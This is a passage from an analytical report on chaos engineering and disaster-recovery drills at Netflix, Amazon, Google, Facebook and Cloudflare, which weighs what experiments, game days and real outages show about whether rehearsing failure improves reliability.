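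- 100 for a Hystrix wrapper, or 1 for a plain call
- 1,000 if at least 10% of incoming requests trigger it, 100 if 1% to 10% do, 10 if 0.1% to 1% do, and 0 if fewer do
- 1 plus the number of retries
- the number of plain calls inside the wrapper, or of wrappers around the plain call

A Hystrix wrapper that half of all requests trigger, with one retry and one call inside, has a criticality of 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 200,000. Monocle multiplies this by 3 for an experiment in which the call fails outright, by 2 for a delay just short of the timeout, and by 1 for a delay that exceeds it. It then multiplies the result by +1 if the experiment looks safe and by −1 if it does not, so a safe failure experiment on this wrapper scores 200,000 × 3 × 1 = 600,000. The table compares this wrapper with two less busy ones.

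| Share of requests that trigger the wrapper | Retries | Criticality | Score for a safe failure experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| 5% | 0 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.05% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Monocle runs only experiments that score above zero, starting with the highest. It skips any that it has run recently or that revealed a problem nobody has looked at yet. The weights in the score are the team's rules of thumb, and Basiri and colleagues do not test whether a high score predicts a weakness. If fewer than one request in a thousand triggers a call, that call always scores zero and Monocle never tests it. This is reasonable because engineers would learn almost nothing from so little traffic, but it means that rarely used features have to be tested in other ways.

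An experiment counts as unsafe if, for example, the call has no fallback, the information about the call is out of date, or somebody has recorded that its failure harms customers. Tucker told Gremlin that the team also checked whether a fallback had worked within the previous four days. If a fallback was already failing, the team reported it to the service's owners and did not run the experiment. Monocle therefore follows the O'Reilly book's rule of injecting only faults that the system should survive. It mostly tests fallbacks that look sound, so any problems it finds are ones that the owners had missed and the available records did not show.

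### A timeout that was too generous

Monocle's experiments revealed several wrongly set timeouts, and some services that were more important to the business than their owners had intended. In one case that Basiri and colleagues describe, ChAP added about 900 milliseconds to a call inside a Hystrix wrapper to imitate a slow service. A wrapper has a pool of threads, ten by default, and each thread can wait for only one call at a time. Soon every thread was waiting. Hystrix rejected new calls and served the fallback instead, and then for a while it served the fallback to everyone without trying the real service.

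Some arithmetic with invented traffic figures shows how this happens. Suppose a server makes 50 such calls a second, each normally taking 50 milliseconds. On average, 50 × 0.05 = 2.5 threads are busy. With 900 milliseconds added to each call, the server would need 50 × 0.95 = 47.5 threads, but it has only ten. With a 200-millisecond timeout, each thread could get through at least five calls a second, so ten threads could get through 50 however slow the other service became. In the real case, the timeout was far longer than 99% of normal calls took, and the fix was to shorten it.

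A programmer who tested this code with one slow call would have seen nothing wrong, because that call would have found a free thread. The weakness appeared only when a server under normal load called a slow service, and ChAP's small copies reproduce those conditions. It therefore supports the case for live experiments better than most of the bugs Yuan and colleagues studied, which a small test could reproduce.

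Engineers found other mistakes without running any experiment. Monocle had to collect settings scattered across Netflix's systems to choose its experiments, and engineers could see contradictions once those settings were on one page. One warning was about a wrapper that timed out after one second, although the call inside it was allowed four. Some of the benefit therefore came from reading the configuration, which takes less effort than injecting faults and doesn't harm anyone.

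Basiri and colleagues do not say how many experiments they ran, how many weaknesses these exposed or how serious the weaknesses were. Their cases show that the platform can find real defects, but a company could not use them to estimate its return on investment. The work also took considerable labour. A false alarm would have made service owners lose trust in the team, so a team member checked each apparent weakness by hand, a job the paper calls "time-consuming and tedious". Tucker told Gremlin that the team had sometimes turned Monocle off because it found problems faster than people could trace them. For example, a faulty fallback three layers down might pass through every service correctly and show up only as an error message from a television.

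### What small groups hide

When ChAP finds no difference between its groups, the fault may still have done harm too small to detect. Suppose each group would normally start 50,000 videos during an experiment. If the starts are independent, chance alone will typically make the two totals differ by about √(50,000 + 50,000) ≈ 316. Engineers need a gap of about twice that, or 632 starts, to be reasonably sure the effect is real. That is 1.3% of a group's total, so they could miss a fault that stops 1% of customers from watching.

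Faults that affect only rare devices are the hardest to detect. Netflix runs on thousands of types of device, and they do not all respond to a fault in the same way. If a brand of television accounts for 0.1% of video starts and a fault stops it from playing anything, the treatment group loses 50 starts out of 50,000, far less than the 316 that chance produces. Each group would need about eight million starts, or 160 times as many, for this loss to stand out in the totals.

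Counting starts for that television alone would reveal the problem, since there would be about 50 in one group and none in the other. But an engineer who made a separate comparison for each of 1,000 device types, at the usual 5% level, would get about 50 false alarms per experiment. A stricter level would remove most of them, but the engineer could then conclude nothing about devices that start only a handful of videos. Basiri and colleagues were reluctant to put a larger share of rare devices into the experiment instead, because that increases the blast radius for those customers.

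Counting errors instead can mislead, even though errors are uncommon enough that a few extra ones should be noticeable. A single device that repeatedly fails and retries can produce enough errors to make its whole group look unhealthy. Tucker found that in one experiment each lost video start came with four reported errors, because the app retried automatically and reported every attempt.

By the time of these later accounts, Netflix had partial remedies. Its engineers could restrict an experiment to one type of device, which helps if they already suspect that type. They also repeated experiments in different regions and at different times of day to cover different mixes of devices, while keeping the share of users small. Tucker advised against using the method on services with little traffic, because nobody could tell that a group was failing and customers would stay in it. The team also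 did not experiment on the sign-up pages for new customers, because it could not yet monitor them well enough.

### A passed experiment and an incident

Basiri and colleagues also report an experiment that was wrongly reassuring. ChAP made calls to a service return an error, and the rest of the system kept working. Netflix nevertheless had an incident involving that service, when none of its servers appeared in the directory that programs use to find one another. Having no server to call evidently affected calling programs differently from getting an error back. FIT could produce only one kind of error at each point, so it had not tested this failure.

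The ChAP team had made much the same simplification as Alvaro and Tymon, that most faults look like an error or a delay to the calling program. The incident shows the limits of this simplification, since a clean result covers only the faults that the tool can imitate. Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues had already identified another gap, that FIT worked only on requests from customers' devices and so could not inject faults into the calls a service makes while starting up.

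Fault-injection code can itself cause faults, and each safeguard in ChAP adds more software that can fail. Hochstein showed an error report from inside FIT, which was in a library that every application shared, and advised having "damn good tests" around such code. He also quoted the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's maxim that reliability requires simplicity, but disagreed, arguing that safety adds complexity.

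### From broken services to bad data

Netflix now uses ChAP for much more than fault injection. Its engineers also use it to compare old and new versions of a program, giving the treatment group the new version instead of a fault. In Tucker's example, a new service returned a list in a different order from the old one, which prevented some devices from getting the licence they needed to play a video. ChAP stopped the trial after about a minute.

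By 2026 Netflix was also using ChAP to check data, about every ten minutes. *The Data Canary* (Amados, 2026) describes an incident that began when someone responding to an earlier incident accidentally emptied a data feed for some titles. Customers had trouble playing videos, but Netflix's checks on new software didn't catch the problem because no software had changed. Netflix now tests each new version of its catalogue data in an experiment before releasing it. ChAP sends some real customers to servers using the current catalogue and others to servers using the new one, and Netflix blocks the new version if fewer videos start.

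To test this check, the engineers deliberately corrupted the catalogue, for instance by blocking popular titles. They did so during working hours, on about 0.2% of global traffic, with staff standing by. The check detected the damage in 2.5 to 4 minutes, and the error rate in the treatment group was ten times that in the control group. Amados says that stopping so quickly reduces statistical confidence somewhat. The signal was strong because the titles were popular, so these tests are weaker evidence that the check would detect the loss of an obscure film, which would be as hard to see in the totals as the loss of a rare television.

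Live broadcasts need a different approach, because a large audience arrives almost at once and a trial on 1% of it would not reproduce the load. According to Streaming Learning Center's *Netflix’s Masterclass*, Netflix simulates up to 100,000 video starts a second and injects failures during scheduled exercises.

### One fault today, outages over the years

Some academics did not want to be associated with this work. Hochstein began the 2018 talk with a comment from a reviewer who had rejected a proposed workshop at the 2016 International Conference on Software Engineering: "Chaos engineering should not be endorsed by the ICSE community". One reviewer does not represent a whole discipline, but scepticism was reasonable in 2016, when the best-known example was Chaos Monkey, which had no comparison group. ChAP meets that objection by assigning users at random, and few claims about the reliability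 of large live systems rest on a design this good. It can measure how a particular fault affects video starts among the users and devices in the sample during an experiment of roughly half an hour.

The design does not measure whether the experiments reduce outages at Netflix. To measure that, the company would have to randomise services instead of users, run experiments on only some of them, and count outages for years. Suppose each group had 100 services, each with a serious outage once every five years on average, and the experiments prevented half the outages in their group. After one year, Netflix would expect about 20 outages in the group without experiments and 10 in the group with them. Chance alone typically produces a gap of about √(20 + 10) ≈ 5.5, so even halving outages would not stand out clearly until the second year. The groups would also influence each other, since an outage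 in one service can bring down another, and engineers will apply what they learn from one service to others. Basiri and colleagues report no such comparison.

ChAP may find many real weaknesses but prevent few outages. Monocle concentrates on single faults that engineers expect the system to survive, but Tucker told Gremlin that at Netflix "most outages are some crazy combination of things going wrong" and not something the team can easily verify. Still, a badly chosen timeout can contribute to such a combination, and correcting it might prevent an outage that no experiment would have reproduced.

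## Case reports: failure drills at Amazon and Google

ChAP can show that a program survives a fault, but recovering from a large outage also depends on people, who have to notice the problem, know whom to call, find the instructions and have permission to act. Amazon and Google rehearse these steps in game days, scheduled exercises in which organisers cause or simulate a serious failure and staff respond as they would to a real one. Most of what outsiders know about these drills comes from the people who ran them.

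### GameDay at Amazon

Jesse Robbins, a trained firefighter whose official title at Amazon was Master of Disaster, was responsible for keeping the company's websites available. He created its GameDay exercises in the early 2000s. As the sites grew, their failures became larger and more complicated. Amazon could spend whatever it took to make everything more reliable, or it could accept that things would fail and practise responding. A few big outages around that time made people more willing to try the second approach. Robbins borrowed the fire service's principle that responders stay competent only if they keep drilling.

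The organisers began a drill by briefing the whole company to expect an exercise of a certain size, such as the destruction of a data centre. They did not reveal which data centre or exactly when, but teams usually had a few months to find and remove single points of failure. Then the organisers cut the power to a real facility and let its systems fail. Staff received the usual alerts, for example that certain servers had stopped responding, and followed their normal procedures. For one exercise, Robbins invented a fire, wrote a minute-by-minute timeline of the firefighters' response, and had callers pose as building staff to update the operations team.

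The drills exposed what Robbins calls latent defects, which appear only once something else has failed. Some drills knocked out the monitoring tools that should have detected the failure. A drill could also reveal that recovery depended on a system the engineers had just switched off. Robbins wanted the drills to feel real partly because some administrators kept private machines in reserve for emergencies and would use them only in a convincing disaster.

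Teams had months to prepare for GameDay, so much of its benefit may have come before anyone cut the power. A team that expects to lose a data centre looks for weak points in advance, as Netflix's programmers did once they knew Chaos Monkey was running. A list of what went wrong on the day omits the problems teams had already fixed. But staff who have prepared for months will probably handle a drill better than they would a real fire.

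USENIX's *GameDay*, an account of a talk by Robbins, recommends starting with small failures that everyone knows about and working up to whatever people are most afraid to turn off, even though this last step "will probably cause a disaster". The Netflix engineers' book gives the opposite advice, to inject only faults that the system should survive. That advice suits engineers checking a fallback, for whom a disaster means they misjudged the risk. Robbins's approach is meant to train responders, who get little practice from a drill in which nothing goes wrong.

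### A simulated earthquake at Google

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, founded its Disaster Recovery Testing programme, or DiRT, in 2006. According to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, the programme began with role-playing exercises. Kripa Krishnan, who took it over about a year later, describes its growth in *Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012).

At first DiRT covered only important services that customers used directly. Each major team had to write a safe, non-disruptive test based on a purely theoretical disaster. Some of these tests were not very useful, but they got teams used to taking part. In a later exercise the organisers took down the main servers that managed Google's source code, and discovered several critical functions that depended on those servers and had no copy elsewhere. By 2012 the exercise ran day and night for three or four days, and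 staff knew when it would happen only to within a week or a month. About 20 times as many teams were writing tests as five years earlier, and departments such as finance and human resources had joined in.

After the source-code test, Google simulated an earthquake in the San Francisco Bay Area. The organisers took down a data centre there that housed many internal systems, and found that several services ran nowhere else. Some teams tried to avoid the outage by moving their services to the workstations at their desks. This didn't work, because the simulated earthquake had struck near Google's headquarters in Mountain View and the organisers had therefore disconnected the offices too. Losing the data centre also disrupted the login systems, which locked most teams out of their workstations. Since nobody could work, everyone went to dinner at the same time and overwhelmed the company's cafés.

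Netflix's methods would probably have missed much of this, because no record of a customer's request would show that a team's backup plan relied on a computer under somebody's desk. When engineers took down a network in São Paulo during another Google drill, Google's links in Mexico also broke because of a dependency nobody had known about. In another exercise, engineers switched off a data centre and many of its machines would not come back online. The engineers took a night and a day to discover that the system had run out of network addresses to assign.

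### Plans that nobody could find

In the earthquake exercise, offices elsewhere had to take over emergency duty around the clock. Sending them the alerts required changing a setting, but the change depended on a system that the outage had affected. The software that tracked internal approvals moved to another site successfully, but it was useless there because everyone who could give approvals, or appoint someone else to give them, was in Mountain View and out of reach.

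Google had a written plan for communicating in an emergency. In the first drill, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, and they learned that the line could hold only 40. During another call, somebody put the line on hold, so everyone else heard hold music, and nobody knew how to disconnect that caller.

Google had also bought satellite phones for senior engineers and executives. The DiRT team simulated an earthquake to test them, and Krishnan told Business Insider that no one managed to use theirs. People could not find the phones or had not charged them, and some would have had to climb onto a roof to get a signal, which is unsafe after an earthquake. Krishnan said that without the test, Google would have kept spending money on the phones.

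A case report is good evidence for findings like these. Nobody needs a control group to establish that a 40-person phone line is too small for a call with 100 people. Reading the plan would not have revealed the problem, because the plan looked adequate until people used it.

A drill about diesel fuel is harder to interpret. The organisers simulated a long power cut at a data centre, whose staff had to buy a large amount of fuel for the generators without the usual approvals from headquarters. Google had a documented procedure for emergency spending, but the staff did not know where to find it. Instead they found an employee who offered to put the six-figure bill on a personal credit card. Krishnan treats this as a failure of documentation, which it was, but the staff had also found a way to get the fuel. In the later interview, Krishnan said that people should practise until they have the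 right ideas and that Google would then "trust them to wing it".

### Rules for a safe drill

A technical team with members from across the company reviews every DiRT test, and every test must come with a plan to revert it. Engineers can first try a new test in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, although its settings may differ from those of the live system. A team that already knows its service cannot survive a test can put the service on a list of exemptions. The service has then "prefailed", and Google gains nothing by causing an outage to confirm it. A service whose owners are confident it would survive must still go through the test, because no service can "prepass".

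Krishnan said in *Google Vs. Zombies -- And Worse* (Claburn, 2013) that the number of exempt applications had fallen to almost none. This is one of the few signs of progress in these accounts, but it is indirect. Fewer exemptions mean that more teams expected to pass, and some may have been wrong.

While the tests run, experts in a command centre watch all of them and step in to stop a test or repair the damage. According to Treynor (2020), in *Building resilient systems to weather the unexpected*, Google avoids affecting users by taking down only capacity it does not need at that moment. If the engineers cannot fix the problem in time, the organisers end the test before demand rises again. Alerts sent during a drill are labelled as tests so that real emergencies come first. But in one exercise, the organisers shut down the building that housed the alerting system. The alerts piled up, and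 when engineers reversed the test, thousands arrived at once with nothing to distinguish the real ones.

The staff in the command centre also have to work out which problems their test has caused. During one large network test, they noticed that an app with millions of users was slowing down and did not know whether they were responsible. Stopping the test at that moment would also have been dangerous. It took them 15 minutes, with shouting and tears, to establish that the test was not the cause. ChAP's engineers can compare affected users with a control group, but there is no control group when an exercise disrupts an entire network.

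Afterwards, participants file a bug report for everything that broke, including procedures. Krishnan said in 2012 that hundreds of services produced about a thousand issues per exercise, and that the organisers could close 80% to 85% of them with little effort of their own. That would leave 150 to 200 open each time, probably including many of the hardest, because a company-wide problem needs several departments to agree on a solution.

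### When the drill causes the outage

Even when it goes well, DiRT occupies hundreds of engineers and operations staff for several days. Krishnan acknowledges that it has also caused accidental outages and, in some cases, lost revenue, but gives no figures. *Emergency Response*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, describes one test that went wrong.

The engineers wanted to find out whether anything had a hidden dependency on a test database, one of about a hundred databases in a larger system. They planned to block all access to it. Within minutes of starting the test, they received reports from many services that people inside and outside Google could not use key systems. The engineers correctly assumed that their test was the cause and stopped it at once, but their attempt to reverse the permissions change failed.

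They then turned to a method they had tested before, which restored permissions on the backup copies of the database. Meanwhile, they asked developers to fix a flaw in the shared code that programs used to reach the databases. Some affected teams changed their settings to avoid the test database. Everything was working again within an hour.

Google's reviewers had examined the test thoroughly and thought its scope was well defined. They expected it to affect one database in a hundred, but they based that estimate on the same understanding of the system that the test was meant to check. Any drill that looks for hidden dependencies has this problem, because engineers can't reliably predict the blast radius without knowing all the dependencies.

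The engineers had never tried the rollback procedure in a test environment, so it was another piece of recovery code that had hardly ever run. Google now requires thorough testing of rollback procedures before a large drill. The engineers also failed to follow a new incident response process, which the company had introduced a few weeks earlier and not yet explained widely. As a result, some services and customers may not have known about the outage.

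Whether this test was worth the disruption depends on what the flaw would have done otherwise. Suppose the drill caused one hour of disruption, and an unplanned outage from the same flaw would have lasted four hours because nobody would have known the cause. The drill then saves time on average if the chance of that outage was more than one in four. Google does not estimate the length of such an outage or its probability. It fixed the code quickly and began to repeat the test periodically, so the disruption at least led to a lasting repair.

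### Outages planned for a service that was too reliable

Chubby is a Google lock service. When several copies of a program are running, a lock lets them agree on which one may do a particular job, such as changing a file. Google runs a global version of Chubby with copies in different parts of the world. It failed so rarely that other teams began to write programs that could not work without it. Whenever it failed, those programs failed too, often in ways that customers could see.

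Google's remedy was to take Chubby down on purpose. *Service Level Objectives*, another chapter of the same book, explains that the company sets a target for how well a service should perform. Engineers cause an outage in any quarter when real failures have not already pushed Chubby's availability below its target. If the target were 99.99%, for example, Chubby could be unavailable for about 13 of the 129,600 minutes in a 90-day quarter. If real failures had used up three of those minutes, the engineers could plan an outage of about ten.

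Engineers run DiRT tests to find weaknesses in the system they break, or in whatever depends on it. The Chubby outages also expose some weaknesses, but Google runs them mainly to change how other teams write software, as Chaos Monkey did at Netflix. Google accepts a small, certain harm every quarter to make a rarer and larger failure less damaging.

Ross and Rensin (2017), in *SLOs, SLIs, SLAs, oh my*, describe a similar exercise with some servers that Google had provided only for testing. The servers could be down for 48 hours before their support team had to start work on them. Experimental services that used them gradually became critical anyway, and an outage of a few hours caused widespread alarm. Now the servers' owners send a warning once a quarter and then block almost every service from using them for several hours. If a serious problem appears, they can quickly lift the block. The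 exercise gives them a list of the services that should not be using the servers, and they help each one to move. This exercise is easier to evaluate than most drills because the owners could count the services on the list each quarter and see whether the number falls. Ross and Rensin do not publish the counts.

### Drills that find nothing, and fixes that may not last

Each of these stories shows that a drill found a real weakness. None gives the number of drills that found nothing, and people seldom tell stories about those. Krishnan did describe one to Claburn, in which the DiRT team tried to simulate a network that was losing some of its data and nobody noticed. The organisers had chosen a time of day with almost no traffic, and they would have had to cause a full outage to produce any effect. Krishnan concluded that Google was "super-resilient" to that fault, but the test may have been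 too weak, since the same loss of data could have caused trouble at a busy hour.

The number of published accounts also makes the evidence look larger than it is. Krishnan's article, Claburn's article and the Business Insider interview all describe the conference call with the hold music, which was a single programme's experience.

There is even less evidence on whether fixes last. Krishnan said in 2012 that Google had just repeated some tests that had caused serious failures two or three years earlier, and that staff could now resolve the problems easily. This is encouraging, but nobody outside the company knows how Google chose which tests to repeat. A fix to a program stays in place until somebody changes the code, whereas people forget their training and leave their jobs. Google warns that responders lose their skills without routine practice, which slows recovery.

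Hurricane Sandy, which struck the New York area in October 2012, tested Google's preparations after six years of drills. According to Krishnan, the company's technical systems came through well, but the storm exposed "a lot of gaps" in its plans for people. Employees had flooded homes, no electricity or no way to look up whom to contact, and their questions overwhelmed the managers handling the incident. The DiRT team simulated this in its next exercise by bombarding incident managers with messages, such as requests to pay for expensive flights home, and the managers coped well.

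### Drills in 2025 and 2026

Amazon now runs far more fault-injection experiments than people could organise by hand. AWS (2025) reports more than 6,800 for the 2025 Prime Day, the company's annual sale, up from 733 before the 2024 sale. It attributes the increase partly to a new ability to disrupt the network connections of more kinds of program, and partly to building the experiments into the automatic process that tests and releases new software. AWS does not disclose how many of the 6,800 found a problem. Experiments that run automatically with each software release have little in common with Robbins's drills, because nobody has to respond to them.

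Some of Amazon's experiments still involve people. AWS's *Any Day Can Be Prime Day* describes one from the team that keeps the store's search engine running. The hypothesis is that when too many searches arrive and errors begin to rise, pulling an "emergency lever" that turns off less important services should keep errors and delays within set limits. The experiment tests the lever and can also show whether the limits are realistic.

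Both companies sell similar tools to their cloud customers. In August 2026 AWS (2026) added ready-made tests to its Resilience Hub. The Hub injects a fault, such as the loss of a data centre or a region, and checks whether the customer's service recovers within a time the customer chose. Google released an early version of its own tool the same month. Owen (2026), in *Simplify your resilience testing strategy with Fault Injection Testing*, explains that the tool first does a dry run, which lists what the fault will affect without changing anything. A timer ends the fault, and the customer can stop it sooner. These features address two of the problems in the database test, an unexpected blast radius and a failed reversal. However, a dry run can list only the resources that the fault affects directly. For now Google advises customers to use the tool outside production.

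Google's drills still involve people. Ward (2023), in *Large Scale Incident Management at Google*, says that DiRT tests include removing staff who have important knowledge, changing the settings of live services, and starting services with known bugs. One purpose is to shorten real incidents by making the response a habit.

Google has also begun to look beyond drills that start with something breaking. A chapter on safety engineering in *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) covers major outages in which no single component fails, so a team preparing for one has no obvious machine to switch off. The chapter opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly could not find them.

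## Real outages at companies that rehearse failure

A real outage is a better test of whether rehearsal works than a drill, because nobody can choose the fault, set the time or call it off, provided someone can tell how the outage would have gone without rehearsal. Netflix, Facebook, Amazon and Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up other companies' websites, have all published accounts of outages that happened after they began rehearsing.

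### 218 database servers restart

In late September 2014 Amazon had to restart about 10% of its cloud servers to patch a security flaw in Xen, the software that splits its physical machines into virtual ones. Netflix learned in advance that the restarts would hit 218 of the more than 2,700 machines, or nodes, that ran its Cassandra database. Losing a database node is worse than losing an ordinary server, because the replacement starts without the data. Bruce Wong, who managed Netflix's chaos engineering, explains in InfoQ's *How Netflix Handled the Reboot of 218 Cassandra Nodes* that the company could not simply move the nodes to new machines, because those might have been due for a restart too.

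Twenty-two of the 218 nodes did not come back, because the hardware under them failed to restart. Netflix's software detected the missing nodes and replaced them all with little help from staff, and the company reported no downtime that weekend. In *A State of Xen*, Wong and Kalantzis (2014) credit Chaos Monkey, which had been terminating live Cassandra nodes for about a year, and write that without it the story "would have ended much differently".

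That may be true, but Netflix had other protection. Cassandra kept three copies of all data on different nodes, and Wong told InfoQ that it could keep working after losing up to two-thirds of a cluster. A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose the 2,700 nodes form a single ring, and each node's data is also on the next two. There are then 2,700 trios of neighbouring nodes, and Netflix loses data only if every node in some trio disappears. If 22 random nodes disappear, the expected number of lost trios is:

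2,700 × (22 × 21 × 20) / (2,700 × 2,699 × 2,698) ≈ 0.0013

So even if nobody had replaced any nodes, the chance of losing any data would have been about one in 800. Netflix had several clusters, so the figure is only a guide. If all 218 nodes had gone down at once, the same formula gives 1.4 trios, enough to make some data unavailable for a while. The restarts came one by one over a few days, which also helped. Netflix's database team was on high alert throughout and had restarted a node beforehand to see what would happen.

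Chaos Monkey's contribution is also hard to separate from that of the replacement software. In *Introducing Chaos to C*, Kalantzis, Do and colleagues (2013) write that the database's redundant design, reliable monitoring and automatic repair let them run Chaos Monkey on Cassandra. Wong recalled that the main obstacle was psychological, and that once the team had accepted deliberate failures in a database, it only had to write the automation. Chaos Monkey probably gave the team a reason to write that software and a year of evidence that it worked. Another team could have written and tested the same software without Chaos Monkey, but there is no such team with 218 restarting nodes to compare.

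The case suggests that practice can carry over to a somewhat different event. Netflix had used Chaos Gorilla to remove a third of its machines at once, but it had never before lost a tenth of them one at a time over several days. Each loss still involved only one node, which Netflix had rehearsed many times with Chaos Monkey.

### A region in trouble

A year later Netflix faced a larger failure. DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, a brief network fault at 2:19am Pacific time on 20 September 2015 disconnected some of DynamoDB's storage servers in the US-East region. Each of these servers then queried a central directory for the list of data it was responsible for. These lists had grown much longer in recent months because customers had adopted a new feature, and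 some now took nearly all the time allowed before a request timed out.

When many servers queried the directory at once, it responded too late. The servers stopped accepting customers' requests and retried their queries, which kept the directory overloaded after the network had recovered. Soon about 55% of requests to DynamoDB were failing. Engineers tried to add capacity, but the directory was too overloaded to process their commands. At 5:06am they paused requests to the directory, and two hours later most customers could work normally.

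More than 20 other Amazon services failed along with DynamoDB. Netflix moved its traffic to another region, as it did in its Chaos Kong exercises. Netflix's *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) concedes a "brief availability blip" and credits the exercises with preventing anything worse. The exercises had exposed weaknesses in the failover, and engineers had fixed them before the outage. According to Heath's *AWS outage* (2015), Netflix users were among those who reported problems that day. Netflix's post includes a graph of video starts during an exercise but not during the outage.

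Netflix could move its traffic only because it kept its data in more than one region. Adrian Cockcroft, a former Netflix architect, put the extra cost at about 25% and called it an insurance policy. Drills could not have replaced that second copy, but without them the switch might have failed, and preventing this is the benefit that Netflix claims for Chaos Kong. Measuring that benefit would require a comparison with a company that had the same redundancy but ran no exercises. Tinder and Airbnb also had trouble that day, but they are a poor comparison, since they may have relied on DynamoDB more heavily or had no second region. Companies that rehearse failures probably also spend more on reliability in general.

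### How Facebook empties a data centre

Netflix's two cases are single events, while Facebook has described a much longer series. The company, now called Meta, began its large drills after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. The storm spared its two data centres on the US east coast, but its engineers wondered what would happen if they lost one. Jay Parikh, then head of engineering, admitted that the first couple of drills did not go well, although users noticed nothing. Sverdlik (2016) reports in *What Facebook Has Learned from Regularly Shutting Down Entire Data Centers* that traffic swung so wildly that an engineer seeing the graph would have suspected bad data. Parikh's team also learned that a data centre takes much longer to bring back than to take down.

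Facebook then built Maelstrom, a program that drains a data centre by moving its work elsewhere. Veeraraghavan, Meza and colleagues describe it in *Maelstrom* (2018). A request from a user's phone first reaches a small Facebook site nearby, which passes it to one of the large data centres. Each data centre has a weight that determines its share of the requests. Maelstrom lowers the failing data centre's weight to zero, usually in several steps, such as 20% at a time. After each step it checks that the other data centres are healthy and gives their caches time to fill.

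This is enough for ordinary web pages, which any data centre can produce. A messaging app is harder to move because it keeps a connection open to one particular machine. Maelstrom first directs new connections to other data centres. Once few enough old connections remain, it gradually closes them, and the phones reconnect elsewhere. Closing them all at once would require too much computing, because each new connection takes a lot to set up. If only one copy of a database accepts changes, Maelstrom gives that role to a copy in another data centre, then moves the traffic there.

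The order of these steps matters. If Maelstrom drained a service before the web servers that call it, those servers would fetch every answer from a distant data centre, and pages would load slowly. Engineers record the steps and their order in a runbook. The runbook for one data centre's user-facing traffic had 79 tasks and 109 rules about which tasks must wait for others. Maelstrom runs tasks in parallel wherever the rules allow. If a safety check fails or a task takes unusually long, Maelstrom stops and calls a person. This happens about once in several dozen tests.

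The table shows how long Facebook took to empty a whole data centre during a real disaster and refill it after the repair. The last column gives the time Veeraraghavan and colleagues calculate it would have taken to handle the services one after another.

| Stage | With Maelstrom | One service at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Drain web traffic | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Drain all user-facing traffic | 40 minutes | 4.4 hours |
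| Drain all traffic, including internal services | 110 minutes | 11.5 hours |
| Restore web traffic | 50 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Restore all traffic | 2 hours | 11.2 hours |

### Weekly drains and quarterly storms

Facebook keeps the runbooks accurate by using them. Several times a week, Maelstrom drains the data centre that has gone longest without a test. The tests vary in length and time of day, and staff get involved only if something unexpected happens. Users should notice nothing. If they do, engineers find out why, fix the problem and schedule another test.

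Once a quarter Facebook runs a harsher exercise called a storm test, in which engineers also stop all calls between services, halt the copying of data, and cut the data centre off from the network. This shows whether Facebook's products can do without the data centre altogether, while a drain test shows that Facebook can move its users away from one that is still working. The storm test is closer to Google's DiRT.

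The first drain tests covered only the web servers. They took more than 10 hours, with many interruptions as engineers found hidden dependencies. By 2018 Maelstrom could drain all user-facing traffic, from many more services, in less than 40 minutes. Facebook was improving Maelstrom throughout this period, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from practice. But the tests supplied much of the information Maelstrom needed. In one test, operators restored web traffic after 55 minutes while a service it depended on was still drained. Errors rose with the traffic and continued until minute 375, when an operator restored the missing service. Engineers then added the dependency to the runbook.

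Veeraraghavan and colleagues found that drain tests revealed such dependencies more reliably than analysing logs and traces. This counts against methods like Alvaro's, which depend on traces. Facebook's engineers also recall that, before they tested regularly, real emergencies often lasted longer because the recovery tools had not kept up with changes in the software. They give no figures for those delays, but they are at least comparing the same company before and after regular testing began.

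### More than a hundred emergencies

Facebook used Maelstrom in more than 100 real incidents in about four years. Power or network failures took out one or more data centres only a handful of times a year. Software incidents were about ten times as common, but engineers ended most of those by undoing a change, so only some required a drain.

Damage to fibre-optic cables once removed over 85% of the network capacity connecting a data centre to the rest of Facebook. Operators moved most user-facing traffic away in about 17 minutes and everything else within about an hour and a half. They used the remaining capacity to keep the stored data up to date, which made it easier to bring users back. Repairing the network took several hours.

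In another incident, engineers changed a search program's configuration throughout one data centre, which triggered an old bug and crashed every copy of the program there at once. Facebook detected the problem in 2 minutes and drained search traffic from the data centre in another 7, while finding the cause took 20. Users therefore had about 9 minutes of trouble instead of at least 22, a reduction of about 60%. Engineers continued the diagnosis after moving users elsewhere, so this case, unlike Netflix's, gives a rough estimate of what would have happened without the drain. The comparison shows the value of being able to drain a data centre, but it is only indirect evidence for rehearsing the drain. Facebook uses the same runbooks in tests and emergencies, and an untested one might not have worked.

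Bringing a data centre back into service can cause an outage of its own. After a network failure, Maelstrom had stopped a storage system in the affected data centre from copying data. When engineers switched the copying back on, the system transferred data at more than ten times its usual rate to catch up. This used up the network's capacity, so other important services could not move data between regions and users had to wait. Facebook responded by limiting how much of the network each service could use. A short drill would probably have missed the problem, because the amount of data to copy grows with the length of the interruption.

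Draining also needs spare capacity in the other data centres, and it can make some failures worse. If a malformed request crashes the servers that receive it, sending it elsewhere will crash more servers. Maelstrom therefore moves only a small amount of traffic at first and checks the result.

### The same building loses power twice

A Cloudflare outage comes closer to a controlled comparison than any of these. The company's control plane, the website and programming interface customers use to change their settings, runs mainly in three data centres in Oregon. If one fails, the other two should take over. On 2 November 2023 the largest lost all power, and several important services went down.

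Cloudflare had rehearsed losing data centres, but it had never taken its largest one fully offline. Prince (2023) explains in *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* that engineers had taken the other two offline, both separately and together. In the largest, they had switched off only the machines that belonged to the shared backup system. Two log-processing programs ran only in that data centre, outside the backup system, and some services that were supposed to survive turned out to depend on them. Cloudflare had also never added several newer products to the backup system.

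For the next few months Cloudflare assigned every engineer it could spare to reliability work. In February 2024 it cut off the building as a test. The test exposed a flaw in the Oregon setup of the service that sends logs to customers, but customers were unaffected because Amsterdam took over. Engineers fixed the flaw. On 26 March the building lost power again.

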